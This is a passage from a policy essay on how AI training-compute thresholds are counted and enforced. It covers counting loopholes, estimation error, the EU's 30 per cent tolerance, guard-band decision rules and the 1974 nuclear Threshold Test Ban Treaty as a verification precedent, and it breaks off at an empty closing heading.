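Counting only the largest model creates a loophole. A developer could combine ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, and the result would still count as below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the risk but say there is no evidence that developers would do this widely. But if a model is made by averaging the parameters of models trained on different data, they add up the compute, counting any shared starting model once. If the models stay separate and a program only chooses between their answers, they don't add up the compute.

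### Low-precision arithmetic

A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can reach a threshold in about half the time if the chips stay equally busy. Arguably, an 8-bit operation is less work and should count as half of a 16-bit one, as it does in effect under American export controls on chips.

The Frontier Model Forum, Erben and colleagues and the Commission all count every operation equally. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. That is a good reason to ignore numerical precision if the purpose is to predict what a model can do.

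The principle is harder to apply to BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual factor of six could fall to 0.16, which they get by dividing six by 38.3, the estimated energy saving. But an operation that uses less energy is still an operation, so this calculation conflicts with their own rule. It would also reduce a total of 10^25 to about 2.7 × 10^23.

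### Why this is not measurement error

Better measurement could not bring the four totals in the example closer together, because the company already knows every amount exactly. Averaging wouldn't help either, because the totals are different quantities, not estimates of the same one. The geometric mean of 9 × 10^24 and 3.4 × 10^25 is about 1.7 × 10^25, which isn't the correct total under any of the rules.

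Measurement errors can raise or lower a total, but leaving something out always lowers it. Erben and colleagues blur this distinction when they propose that developers needn't track minor activities in detail if these add up to less than 20 per cent of training compute. They chose 20 per cent because it is slightly more than the typical measurement error after averaging two estimates. In the example, synthetic data makes up 16 per cent of the Commission's total, so a developer could leave it out under the 20 per cent rule and bring the model below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would let regulators ask developers to count such items, but this helps only if the regulator knows to ask.

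Counting rules affect some models more than others, so no single margin of error could fit them all. A model with no synthetic data, teacher, failed runs or merged parts could have the same total under all four sets of rules, while a distilled model's total could vary by a factor of 30.

Public lists of large models also depend on what is counted. Epoch AI adds up pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out synthetic data generation, which EU law includes. Its count of more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025 may therefore differ from the number above the EU's threshold, even if every estimate was accurate.

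### What a written standard would settle

The differences might disappear if everyone agreed on a written standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called on standards bodies to develop one. It contrasts the current situation with financial accounting, where common principles let outsiders compare companies' results.

A standard could settle the largest differences in the example by specifying whether to count teacher models, private synthetic data and failed runs, whether to add up the compute of merged models, and how to treat low-precision operations. The Commission's guidelines already answer most of these questions for the EU. If all developers followed them, the company's total would be 1.08 × 10^25, and the other three totals would no longer matter for EU law.

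The guidelines still leave some cases unclear. The Commission counts rejected samples of synthetic data but not failed experiments in producing it. Suppose a developer generates a million samples, finds them poor, changes the instructions and generates a million more. The first million could be counted as rejected samples or excluded as a failed experiment. The Commission also excludes tests that only diagnose a model, but a developer may test twenty versions and use the results to decide which one to train further.

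New techniques will create more cases where it's unclear what to count. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to create entire practice environments, including tasks, tools and grading criteria. Epoch AI says that current counting rules don't neatly capture this kind of work. The Commission acknowledges that it can't list everything that should be included. It asks developers to apply its general rule about compute that contributes to capabilities, which two honest developers could interpret differently.

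It is also unclear whether compute used after release counts. Recital 111 covers work done before deployment, but according to Orrick, the final guidelines treat anything the original developer does to a model, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A developer who releases a model at 9 × 10^24 and later adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning could argue that the later work doesn't count. The Commission could reply that both stages belong to one model. Its guidelines aren't binding on developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

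Even the guidelines use two definitions of training compute. The Commission uses the cumulative total to decide whether a model exceeds 10^25. For a model without systemic risk, it counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. In the example, the compute used to generate the private synthetic data counts toward the first total but probably not the second.

A detailed standard would also give developers a reason to move compute into whatever it exempts. Erben and colleagues expect every definition to encourage designs that comply technically but evade its purpose, so regulators would have to keep revising the standard. But a developer might then plan a model around an exempt technique and learn only when training ends that the technique now counts and the model is above the threshold.

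## Does an error of two or three times make a finer threshold meaningless?

Even after a regulator has settled what to count, estimates of compute can be wrong. Well-informed outsiders may be off by a factor of three, and the Commission allows developers an error of 30 per cent. With errors this large, it may seem pointless to argue over whether a threshold should be 10^25, 1.5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25.

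### The case for whole powers of ten

Suppose any estimate may be up to three times too high or three times too low. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then have an estimate anywhere from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. For a model trained with 9 × 10^25, the range would be 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26. If the second model had used any less compute, the two ranges would overlap, and the model trained with less compute could get the higher estimate. We can therefore clearly distinguish two models only if one used at least about nine times as much compute as the other. That is almost a factor of ten, so whole powers of ten are about as fine a scale as the estimates allow.

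Outsiders can't always tell whether a model is above a threshold. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated at or above 10^25. It named another 22 that it believed were below but couldn't confidently rule out, either because the range of its estimate included the threshold or because it had too little information to make an estimate.

With a 30 per cent error, the same reasoning allows a finer scale. Estimates fall between 0.7 and 1.3 times the true value, so the ranges for two models stop overlapping once one model used about 1.9 times (1.3 ÷ 0.7) as much compute as the other. Thresholds of 1, 1.9, 3.4 and 6.4 × 10^25 would be distinguishable, giving nearly four steps per power of ten. The law applies its threshold to developers' figures rather than outsiders' guesses, so the case for whole powers of ten is weakest for legal thresholds.

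### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose a fairground ride has a minimum height of 120 centimetres, and the attendant judges heights by eye, often getting them wrong by 10 centimetres. The attendant would make mistakes with any minimum, but raising it to 130 would still turn away many children who would have been let on at 120.

Compute thresholds work in the same way. Suppose a model's true training compute is 1.5 × 10^25 and the error in its estimate is log-normal, meaning that it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of twice the true value is then as likely as one of half. In a bell curve, 90 per cent of results lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, so if 90 per cent of estimates are within a factor of three of the true value, the standard deviation is ln 3 ÷ 1.645, or 0.668.

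With a threshold of 10^25, the model's compute is 1.5 times the threshold. The gap is ln 1.5, or 0.405, which is 0.61 standard deviations, so the estimate has a 73 per cent chance of also being above the threshold. With a threshold of 2 × 10^25, the model is 0.43 standard deviations below the threshold, and the chance falls to 33 per cent. Doubling the threshold more than halves the model's chance of being covered, even though the error is larger than the change in the threshold.

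| 90 per cent of estimates are within a factor of | Chance of coverage at 10^25 | Chance of coverage at 2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 99% | 4% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% |
| 3 | 73% | 33% |
| 10 | 61% | 42% |
| 31 | 58% | 45% |

The last three rows match Epoch AI's grades of Confident, Likely and Speculative. With a Speculative estimate, doubling the threshold changes the chance by only 13 percentage points. The choice between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 therefore makes little difference for a single model that nobody outside the company knows much about, but with a 30 per cent error it almost completely determines the result.

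The effect of moving the threshold shrinks as the error grows, but it never reaches zero. It is also larger for a group of models than the table suggests. If many models are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, estimation error lifts some above the threshold and drops a similar number below it. Doubling the threshold therefore reduces the expected number of covered models by exactly as much as it would with perfect measurement, although the error changes which models are covered.

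There are fewer models at higher levels of compute, so errors in compute estimates move slightly more models above a threshold than below it. If the number of models falls to about a third with each tenfold increase in compute, a threefold error adds about 6 per cent to the number covered.

The ninefold test in the argument for powers of ten is also stricter than it needs to be. It requires that two ranges not overlap, but when two models differ by almost ninefold, the estimates rank them wrongly only if one is far too high and the other far too low. With independent threefold errors, the estimates correctly rank models that differ ninefold 99 per cent of the time, and a difference of 4.7 times is enough for 95 per cent. Even when one model used only twice as much compute as the other, the estimates rank them correctly 77 per cent of the time, which is poor evidence for a fine but much better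 than chance.

### Errors that everyone shares

So far we have treated each model's error as independent of the others, but some errors affect every estimate because everyone uses the same formula or makes the same assumption. A shared error has the same effect as changing the threshold. If every developer's figure is 50% too high, a threshold of 10^25 is in effect a threshold of 6.7 × 10^24.

Suppose ten models each have a true size of 8 × 10^24, just below a threshold of 10^25. With independent threefold errors, about four of the estimates would exceed the threshold, and the rule would wrongly cover those models. If every estimate were instead 1.5 times too high, all ten would appear at 1.2 × 10^25, and the rule would wrongly cover them all. Adding more models or averaging their estimates wouldn't reveal this shared error.

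Shared errors are easier to correct once someone finds them, because the same correction applies to every estimate. They may also do no harm. If a regulator chose the threshold using estimates that were all 1.5 times too high, and developers reported figures with the same error, the threshold would still divide the models as the regulator intended.

In 2023, outsiders' estimates were the main public guide to the size of models such as GPT-4, but the EU's law applies to developers' own counts, so an error in the estimates could put the threshold in the wrong place. If GPT-4 really took 4 × 10^25 operations rather than the 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates, anyone who chose 10^25 as half of GPT-4's compute would actually have chosen a quarter of it.

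It isn't always possible to tell a shared bias from random error. Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models whose compute it already knew, predicting the compute of each model or family after leaving it out of the calculation. The seven predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Five were too high and two too low, and the geometric mean of the ratios of predicted to true compute was about 1.4. That could be a shared bias, but with only seven predictions and errors this scattered, it could easily be chance.

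Two of the seven estimates fell on the wrong side of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Qwen-2.5 72B, with a true figure of 7.9 × 10^24, was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. A smaller Llama 3 model, with a true figure of 6.3 × 10^24, was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 would have put Qwen's estimate on the correct side and Llama's on the threshold.

Under some proposals, an error in estimating one model's compute would shift the threshold for every developer. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, consider thresholds that cover any model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far, such as a tenth. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10^26, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If that estimate is twice the true figure, the threshold should be 2.5 × 10^25, and models between the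 two would wrongly escape the rule.

### How many models a small move affects

Moving a threshold matters only if there are models near it. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 25 had numerical estimates, and nine of those were between 1 and 2 × 10^25. A threshold of 1.5 × 10^25 would have removed six: two from Inflection and one each from Aramco, Mistral, Huawei and the Chinese company Zhipu. Raising it to 2 × 10^25 would also have removed Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron-4. Three more models, including GPT-4, were just above that, at 2.1 or 2.2 × 10^25.

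Doubling the threshold would therefore have removed nine models from the list, more than a third of those with compute figures. But Epoch AI could not rule out 22 models, so missing information affects a count of covered models based on public sources more than the exact threshold does.

The numbers have probably risen a lot since then. Kumar and Manning forecast them by estimating how much compute the whole industry will use and dividing it among models. They assumed that total AI compute grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year, a weighted average of two estimates, and that 40 per cent of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026. They split that training compute among model sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023, when around 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They then sampled hypothetical models of each size until they had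 used up the compute, and repeated this a thousand times with different assumptions.

| Forecast by Kumar and Manning | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25, median | 45 | 77 |
| 90 per cent interval | 32 to 64 | 51 to 119 |
| Models above 10^26, median | 7 | 24 |
| 90 per cent interval | 3 to 11 | 12 to 38 |

Epoch AI made a forecast a month later using a different method. It projected the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then used the historical spread to place other models below it. Its median forecast was about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, although its more extreme scenarios gave 10 and 80.

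Checks against real counts are encouraging but not stringent. Epoch AI counted 33 models in mid-2025, almost halfway between Kumar and Manning's estimate of 23 for the end of 2024 and their forecast of 45 for the end of 2025. The counts for 2020 to 2023 also fall within their method's intervals, but they had fitted the method to data from those years. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which could provide a better test. The list wouldn't match the forecasts exactly, because both forecasts include models that their developers never offer in the EU.

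Neither forecast has a published median for a threshold of 2 × 10^25, but Kumar and Manning's figures allow a rough calculation. They expect 77 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 24 above 10^26, which leaves 53 in between. If these are spread evenly over the logarithmic scale, about 16 of them are below 2 × 10^25. If there are steadily fewer models towards 10^26, about 23 are. Doubling the EU's threshold would then exclude between a fifth and a third of the models it covers.

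Doubling the American threshold to 2 × 10^26 would affect fewer models but a larger share of those above the threshold. Under the same two assumptions, between 7 and 13 of the 24 models above 10^26 would fall below the new threshold. A threshold near the frontier covers so few models that half of them can be within a factor of two of it.

Even a very small change to the threshold has some effect. With 77 models above the line, raising it by 5 per cent would release one or two of them on average. That change is far smaller than the error in most public estimates, and no regulator could predict which companies would benefit. A threshold of 1.05 × 10^25 would still be a slightly weaker rule than 10^25 and would mean a little less work for the Commission's staff, but the regulator couldn't give a reason for exempting those particular models.

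### Counting error measured in months

Another way to judge an error of two or three times is by how quickly AI changes by that much. The relevant rates are how fast leading developers increase the compute they use, and how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as developers find better methods and data.

The first rate is well established. Epoch AI still reported fivefold yearly growth in November 2026, which means doubling every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives about fivefold, and notes that this pace would make the largest runs roughly 3,000 times larger by 2030. Earlier estimates of fourfold growth would make the doubling time six months. An error of a factor of two in a compute count is therefore equivalent to five or six months of growth at the frontier.

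Growth in training compute may slow soon. According to Epoch AI, frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and runs of more than nine months make little economic sense. Developers could reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, growth would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a factor of two would equal six and a half months of growth, slightly more than now.

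The second rate is much less certain. The usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Newer estimates differ widely, and most are higher.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability was falling. For each level, it fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year by the median of these lines and 60-fold by a weighted average. The paper's guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*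 (February 2026) reviewed the evidence and guessed 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50, but noted that this guess could change from day to day.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) combines four studies into a lower estimate, about 2.5-fold a year. It gives half the weight to a study of the falling price of running finished models, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. The estimate is therefore only partly about training.

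| Estimate of the yearly fall in compute needed | A twofold error equals | A threefold error equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 9 months | 14 months |
| 3-fold (the usual figure) | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 6 months |
| 20-fold (MIRI) | 3 months | 4 months |

The higher estimates of efficiency progress may partly reflect what researchers count. They usually leave the compute used to train a teacher model out of its student's total, which, as Epoch AI points out, makes the student seem to have reached its level of ability with remarkably little compute. A regulator that counted teachers' training in full would see slower progress, because students' totals would be higher.

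Efficiency gains also seem to depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. To match the Transformer's performance, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute at 10^15 operations and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. If the trend holds up to 10^23 operations, all the innovations in the study together improved efficiency about 2.2-fold a year. But the largest experiments used 10^18 operations, a ten-millionth of the EU's 10^25 threshold, so they are weak evidence about models near it.

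Whichever rate is right, what a fixed amount of compute can achieve has changed by far more than any reasonable counting error. In the three years since negotiators agreed on 10^25, a 2.5-fold yearly gain would have made that much compute about 16 times as effective, a threefold gain 27 times, and a tenfold gain 1,000 times. If the aim was to cover models of a certain ability, choosing 2 × 10^25 instead of 10^25 in 2023 would have been a much smaller mistake than leaving either number unchanged until now.

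However, progress in efficiency affects all developers training models at the same time roughly equally, while a random counting error affects one developer and not its competitor. Two companies with identical models could end up on opposite sides of the line because of such an error, and that would matter to them even if the threshold would be out of date in eight months. Fast progress is a good reason not to spend a year debating whether the number should be 1 or 1.5, but it doesn't justify careless counting once the number is law.

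### Not knowing how much compute is dangerous

A far larger uncertainty is how much compute it takes for models to become dangerous, which MIRI stresses that nobody knows. One attempt to estimate it, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, uses scaling laws to bound the compute needed for a model to perform at a human level on a task important enough to transform the economy. MIRI objects that scaling laws predict a model's loss, which means nothing until somebody connects it to what the model can do in the world.

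The treaty proposals would start bans anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27, which gives a rough idea of how wide the uncertainty is. Some of that range reflects different attitudes to risk rather than different beliefs about danger, so it doesn't measure uncertainty alone. But it is reasonable to use in calculations, and it amounts to a factor of about 32 on either side of the middle.

Independent errors on a logarithmic scale combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A factor of 32 is 1.5 orders of magnitude, and a threefold counting error is 0.48. The combined uncertainty about whether a model with a given estimate is past the danger point is therefore √(1.5² + 0.48²), or 1.57 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 37.

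If regulators could count every operation perfectly, the combined uncertainty would fall from a factor of 37 to a factor of 32. If they instead learned enough about danger to halve their uncertainty about it on the logarithmic scale, the combined factor would fall to about 8, even with no improvement in counting. Better counting makes almost no difference until people know far more about what a given amount of compute can produce. For a ban meant to begin where the danger begins, ignorance about danger limits how precise the threshold can usefully be, and nobody knows the right place for it even to within a power of ten.

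A regulator needs much less knowledge to filter for the most advanced models, because it doesn't have to know what is dangerous. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of ability, a task that becomes harder as efficiency improves. Whole powers of ten are too coarse for this filter.

Kumar and Manning forecast that, in a typical year, about 7 new models will fall within half an order of magnitude of the largest training run, about 15 within one order and about 22 within one and a half. Interpolating between those figures suggests that a threshold covering 20 of a year's new models is only four or five times lower than one covering 10. If a regulator starts with 20 models, raising the threshold tenfold would leave about 5, while raising it threefold would leave about 13. The forecasts are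 uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 30 models within one order of magnitude, so the regulator would have to adjust the threshold as real counts came in. It could do so in threefold steps even if each model's compute estimate might be wrong by a factor of three, because most of those errors cancel out in the count.

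## How can a breach be judged when the count is uncertain?

Errors in individual estimates largely cancel when a regulator counts how many models a threshold covers, but not when a company needs to know whether its own model is above the threshold or a regulator is deciding whether to fine that company.

### The EU's 30 per cent tolerance

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. Developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

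If a company reports a figure R, the true value could be anywhere from 0.7 × R to 1.3 × R. The true value could therefore be on either side of the 10^25 threshold whenever R is between 7.7 × 10^24 (10^25 ÷ 1.3) and 1.43 × 10^25 (10^25 ÷ 0.7). This ambiguous band extends 23 per cent below the threshold but 43 per cent above it, because the margin grows with the reported figure.

| Reported figure | Possible true value | Side of the threshold |
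|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | Below |
| 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Above |

The tolerance applies to the accuracy of the estimate and doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. A company that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 must still notify the Commission. But a company that honestly estimates slightly less than 10^25 could have a true total of almost 1.3 × 10^25 and still have met the standard. The AI Act itself contains no such tolerance, and a court could take a stricter view than the Commission.

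Developers can use any method, so they can pick the one that gives the lower estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest estimate from Meta's own inputs was 17 per cent above the lowest. With the same gap, one method might put a smaller model at 9.0 × 10^24 and another at 1.05 × 10^25. Both estimates could meet the 30 per cent standard, but only the higher one would require a notification.

### Who bears the doubt

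The European Commission expects a developer to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the developer must monitor its compute use during training and afterwards, and notify the Commission if the total will reach the threshold.

The developer's best estimate determines whether a model close to the threshold has crossed it. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 doesn't have to prove that its true total is below 10^25. But under the guidelines, a developer may have to notify early if it can foresee that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". A forecast of 9.5 × 10^24 might qualify, but the guidelines don't specify how likely a crossing must be.

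If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it is not as capable as the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason, but the developer has to supply the evidence. This procedure concerns what the model can do, so a company can't use it to rely on a 30 per cent error in the compute count. Being close to the threshold helps, because the Commission considers how far the model exceeds it. The standard for "most advanced" also rises over time. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP used about one forty-fifth of Grok 4's compute, so its developer should have a reasonable case.

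Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the developer's obligations. If the European Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the obligations end when it informs the developer, according to the Commission's FAQ. If it rejects the arguments, the obligations apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

A developer that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it failed to notify because it undercounted in good faith, the record of its assumptions would probably be its best defence.

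### Decision rules from measurement science

Engineers face the same problem when they test whether a product meets a legal limit. JCGM 106, the international guide on the subject, describes several decision rules. Under simple acceptance, the inspector compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. Other rules use a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the value at which the inspector acts. A guard band favours the regulator or the company, depending on which side of the limit it is on.

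With a 30 per cent error, the guard bands would end at the edges of the ambiguous band.

| Decision rule | Model is covered if the report exceeds | Report of 9 × 10^24 | Report of 1.2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard band favouring the regulator | 7.7 × 10^24 | Covered | Covered |
| Simple acceptance | 10^25 | Not covered | Covered |
| Guard band favouring the developer | 1.43 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered |

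The EU's notification rule amounts to simple acceptance, so a model reported at 9 × 10^24 is not covered. The chance that this is a mistake depends on what "within 30 per cent" means, and the guidelines don't give a confidence level. If 95 per cent of true values fall within that range and errors follow a bell curve, the model has a 23 per cent chance of being above 10^25. With the guard band favouring the regulator, a model that just passes has a 2.5 per cent chance of being above the threshold.

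The right choice depends on which mistake is worse. Simple acceptance suits a reporting rule, where neither mistake does much harm. The case for a guard band that favours the regulator is stronger when a ban is meant to prevent a catastrophe. Under the draft treaty's ban at 10^24, developers would then have to keep their estimates below 7.7 × 10^23. But a government about to accuse another of cheating might want a guard band that favours the accused. A treaty could use both bands, with an inspection whenever an estimate fell between the two resulting limits.

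Guard bands also affect how carefully developers measure. If the guard band favours the regulator, a developer that reduces its error from 30 per cent to 5 per cent can report up to 9.5 × 10^24 without being covered, instead of 7.7 × 10^24. If it favours the developer, a larger error lets the developer report a count further above the threshold without being covered, which rewards measuring less accurately.

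### The 150-kiloton limit

The closest precedent for an AI treaty with a compute limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It bans underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons of TNT, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The negotiators left the number to the two leaders. Roland Timerbaev, a senior member of the Soviet delegation, recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that he had expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, raised the figure after learning that the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could easily detect explosions of any of these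 sizes, so the difficulty of monitoring probably didn't decide the number.

Measuring the yield was harder than detecting the explosion. Seismologists calculated it from the magnitude of the seismic waves, which rises with the logarithm of the yield. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) used the formula magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log10(yield in kilotons) for part of the main Soviet test site. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude therefore changes the estimated yield by about a third, so it is natural to express the error as a factor, as with training compute.

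In the 1970s and 1980s, US officials usually described their estimates of nuclear test yields as accurate to a factor of two. This meant that the true yield would be between half and double the estimate in 95 out of 100 cases, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this good enough because they expected to detect repeated tests above the limit and thought a single one would bring little military advantage.

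Because weapon designers couldn't predict yields exactly, the two governments also agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. This understanding covered errors in predicting yields but not errors in the other side's measurements, which caused the dispute that followed.

### Accusations of Soviet breaches

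Both countries began to observe the limit in 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty. The US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. From 1981 to 1990, according to van der Vink and Paine, the US government repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

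Much of the problem was geological. The US had based its formula largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The cold, old rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves much better, so the same explosion looks larger. American scientists had known about this effect since 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

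In 1977, the monitoring centre's scientific panel agreed that estimates of Soviet yields needed a correction for this bias. But to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. If the full correction was 0.35 units of magnitude, a common estimate, applying only half would leave yield estimates about 1.7 times too high on Sykes's formula. A legal test of 90 kilotons would then appear to be at the limit. The panel had in effect built a guard band in favour of the accuser into the estimate itself, where politicians who saw only the final number wouldn't notice it.

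Using a better correction, the Office of Technology Assessment found that the few Soviet tests that still appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit were within the expected random scatter. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above the limit, as did a similar number of American tests. A country that complied with the limit but tested right up to it would produce similar results, because about half of its tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure higher. If it carried out 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the estimates were accurate to a factor of two, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one would measure 225 kilotons or more.

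The Office compared the treaty to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where the police don't ticket a driver whose radar reading is 58.7. It suggested that a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would be needed to conclude that a violation was likely. If estimates were accurate to a factor of two, a quarter of tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would measure above 190, compared with about 4 per cent if they were accurate to a factor of 1.3.

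A country can't count on random measurement errors to hide a breach, though it could exploit a bias that it knew about and the other side didn't. Defence officials told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be 300, which made it sound as if the uncertainty allowed cheating. But a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below, and the chance that three such tests would all measure that low is roughly 1 in 64,000. Even if the US made no accusation until a reading passed 190, a 300-kiloton test would go unchallenged only about one time in ten.

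The people who defended the Soviet record were not all independent of one another. Van der Vink directed the Office's study, Sykes was on its advisory panel, and van der Vink and Paine wanted a complete ban on testing. But Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for differences between the test sites.

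Critics of the treaty argued that a factor-of-two error in the measurements made it basically unverifiable, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, also called distant seismic measurements too inaccurate for effective verification.

The later evidence favours Soviet compliance but doesn't prove it. By 1991, Sykes had made more precise estimates by combining two kinds of seismic wave. Five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 still came out above 150 kilotons, but the highest was only 170. He considered all the tests consistent with compliance, but couldn't rule out breaches of 10 per cent or less. Ifft, a former US negotiator, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that as far as he knows, it is still unclear whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the US did so by accident.

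### Measuring at the test site

Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to measure Soviet explosions on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said the method would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons.

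That figure came from four trials in Nevada and applied only to types of rock the US had experience with. A one-metre error in the distance between the bomb and the cable could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could also achieve a factor of 1.3 if the two countries calibrated them using explosions of known yield. It added that officials had accepted a factor of two in 1974, or about 2.5 by the stricter definition used later. Many people suspected that 1.3 had become the new standard only because CORRTEX was said to achieve it.

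In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its tests. At the American test, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a Washington Post story that van der Vink and Paine cite, while Soviet seismologists reportedly got 140. The State Department said the test complied with the treaty. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 is compatible with a true yield from 125 to 212 kilotons, so the readings didn't show a violation. The Soviet Union could have made the same argument about many of the tests that the US had alleged were violations.

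A new protocol took effect with the treaty in December 1990. It gave each side the right to take measurements at the site of any test above 50 kilotons, to send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons and to use three seismic stations in the other country. The Soviet Union monitored two American tests under these rules, according to Ifft. The US never monitored a Soviet test under them, because the last Soviet test had taken place in October.

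### How far the comparison with AI holds

The worst errors in the nuclear dispute came from a shared bias, and inspectors who estimate compute from outside a data centre could make a similar error. If their formula was based on different chips, they might overestimate every run at the site. They could check for this by taking readings while the developer ran a job with a known number of operations.

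The 1974 treaty required each side to share data on past tests, including their yields, but only after ratification. US senators held up ratification partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. This delayed the exchange until 1988, even though the data would have helped to resolve their doubts. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by requiring calibration before its limits take effect.

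Training compute is harder to count than the yield of an explosion. A single explosion has one physical yield, though the test ban needed a rule for multiple explosions. Its protocol adds together any that occur within a tenth of a second inside a circle two kilometres across. A training run can last for months on chips in several places, and its total compute depends on which activities are counted.

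Other differences make an AI limit easier to enforce. A bomb designer can't stop an explosion at 149 kilotons, but a developer can track compute during training and stop before the total reaches 10^25 operations. There is therefore less reason for an AI treaty to excuse unintended breaches. Developers also have detailed records, which the Commission can demand, whereas the US had to judge most Soviet tests from thousands of kilometres away.

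The US and the Soviet Union together carried out about 500 nuclear tests in the 14 years before ratification, so analysts could look for a pattern instead of relying on any one estimate. A developer may train only a few models near a threshold, so a regulator will often have to judge a single model, which makes the company's records more important.

### Staying just below the line

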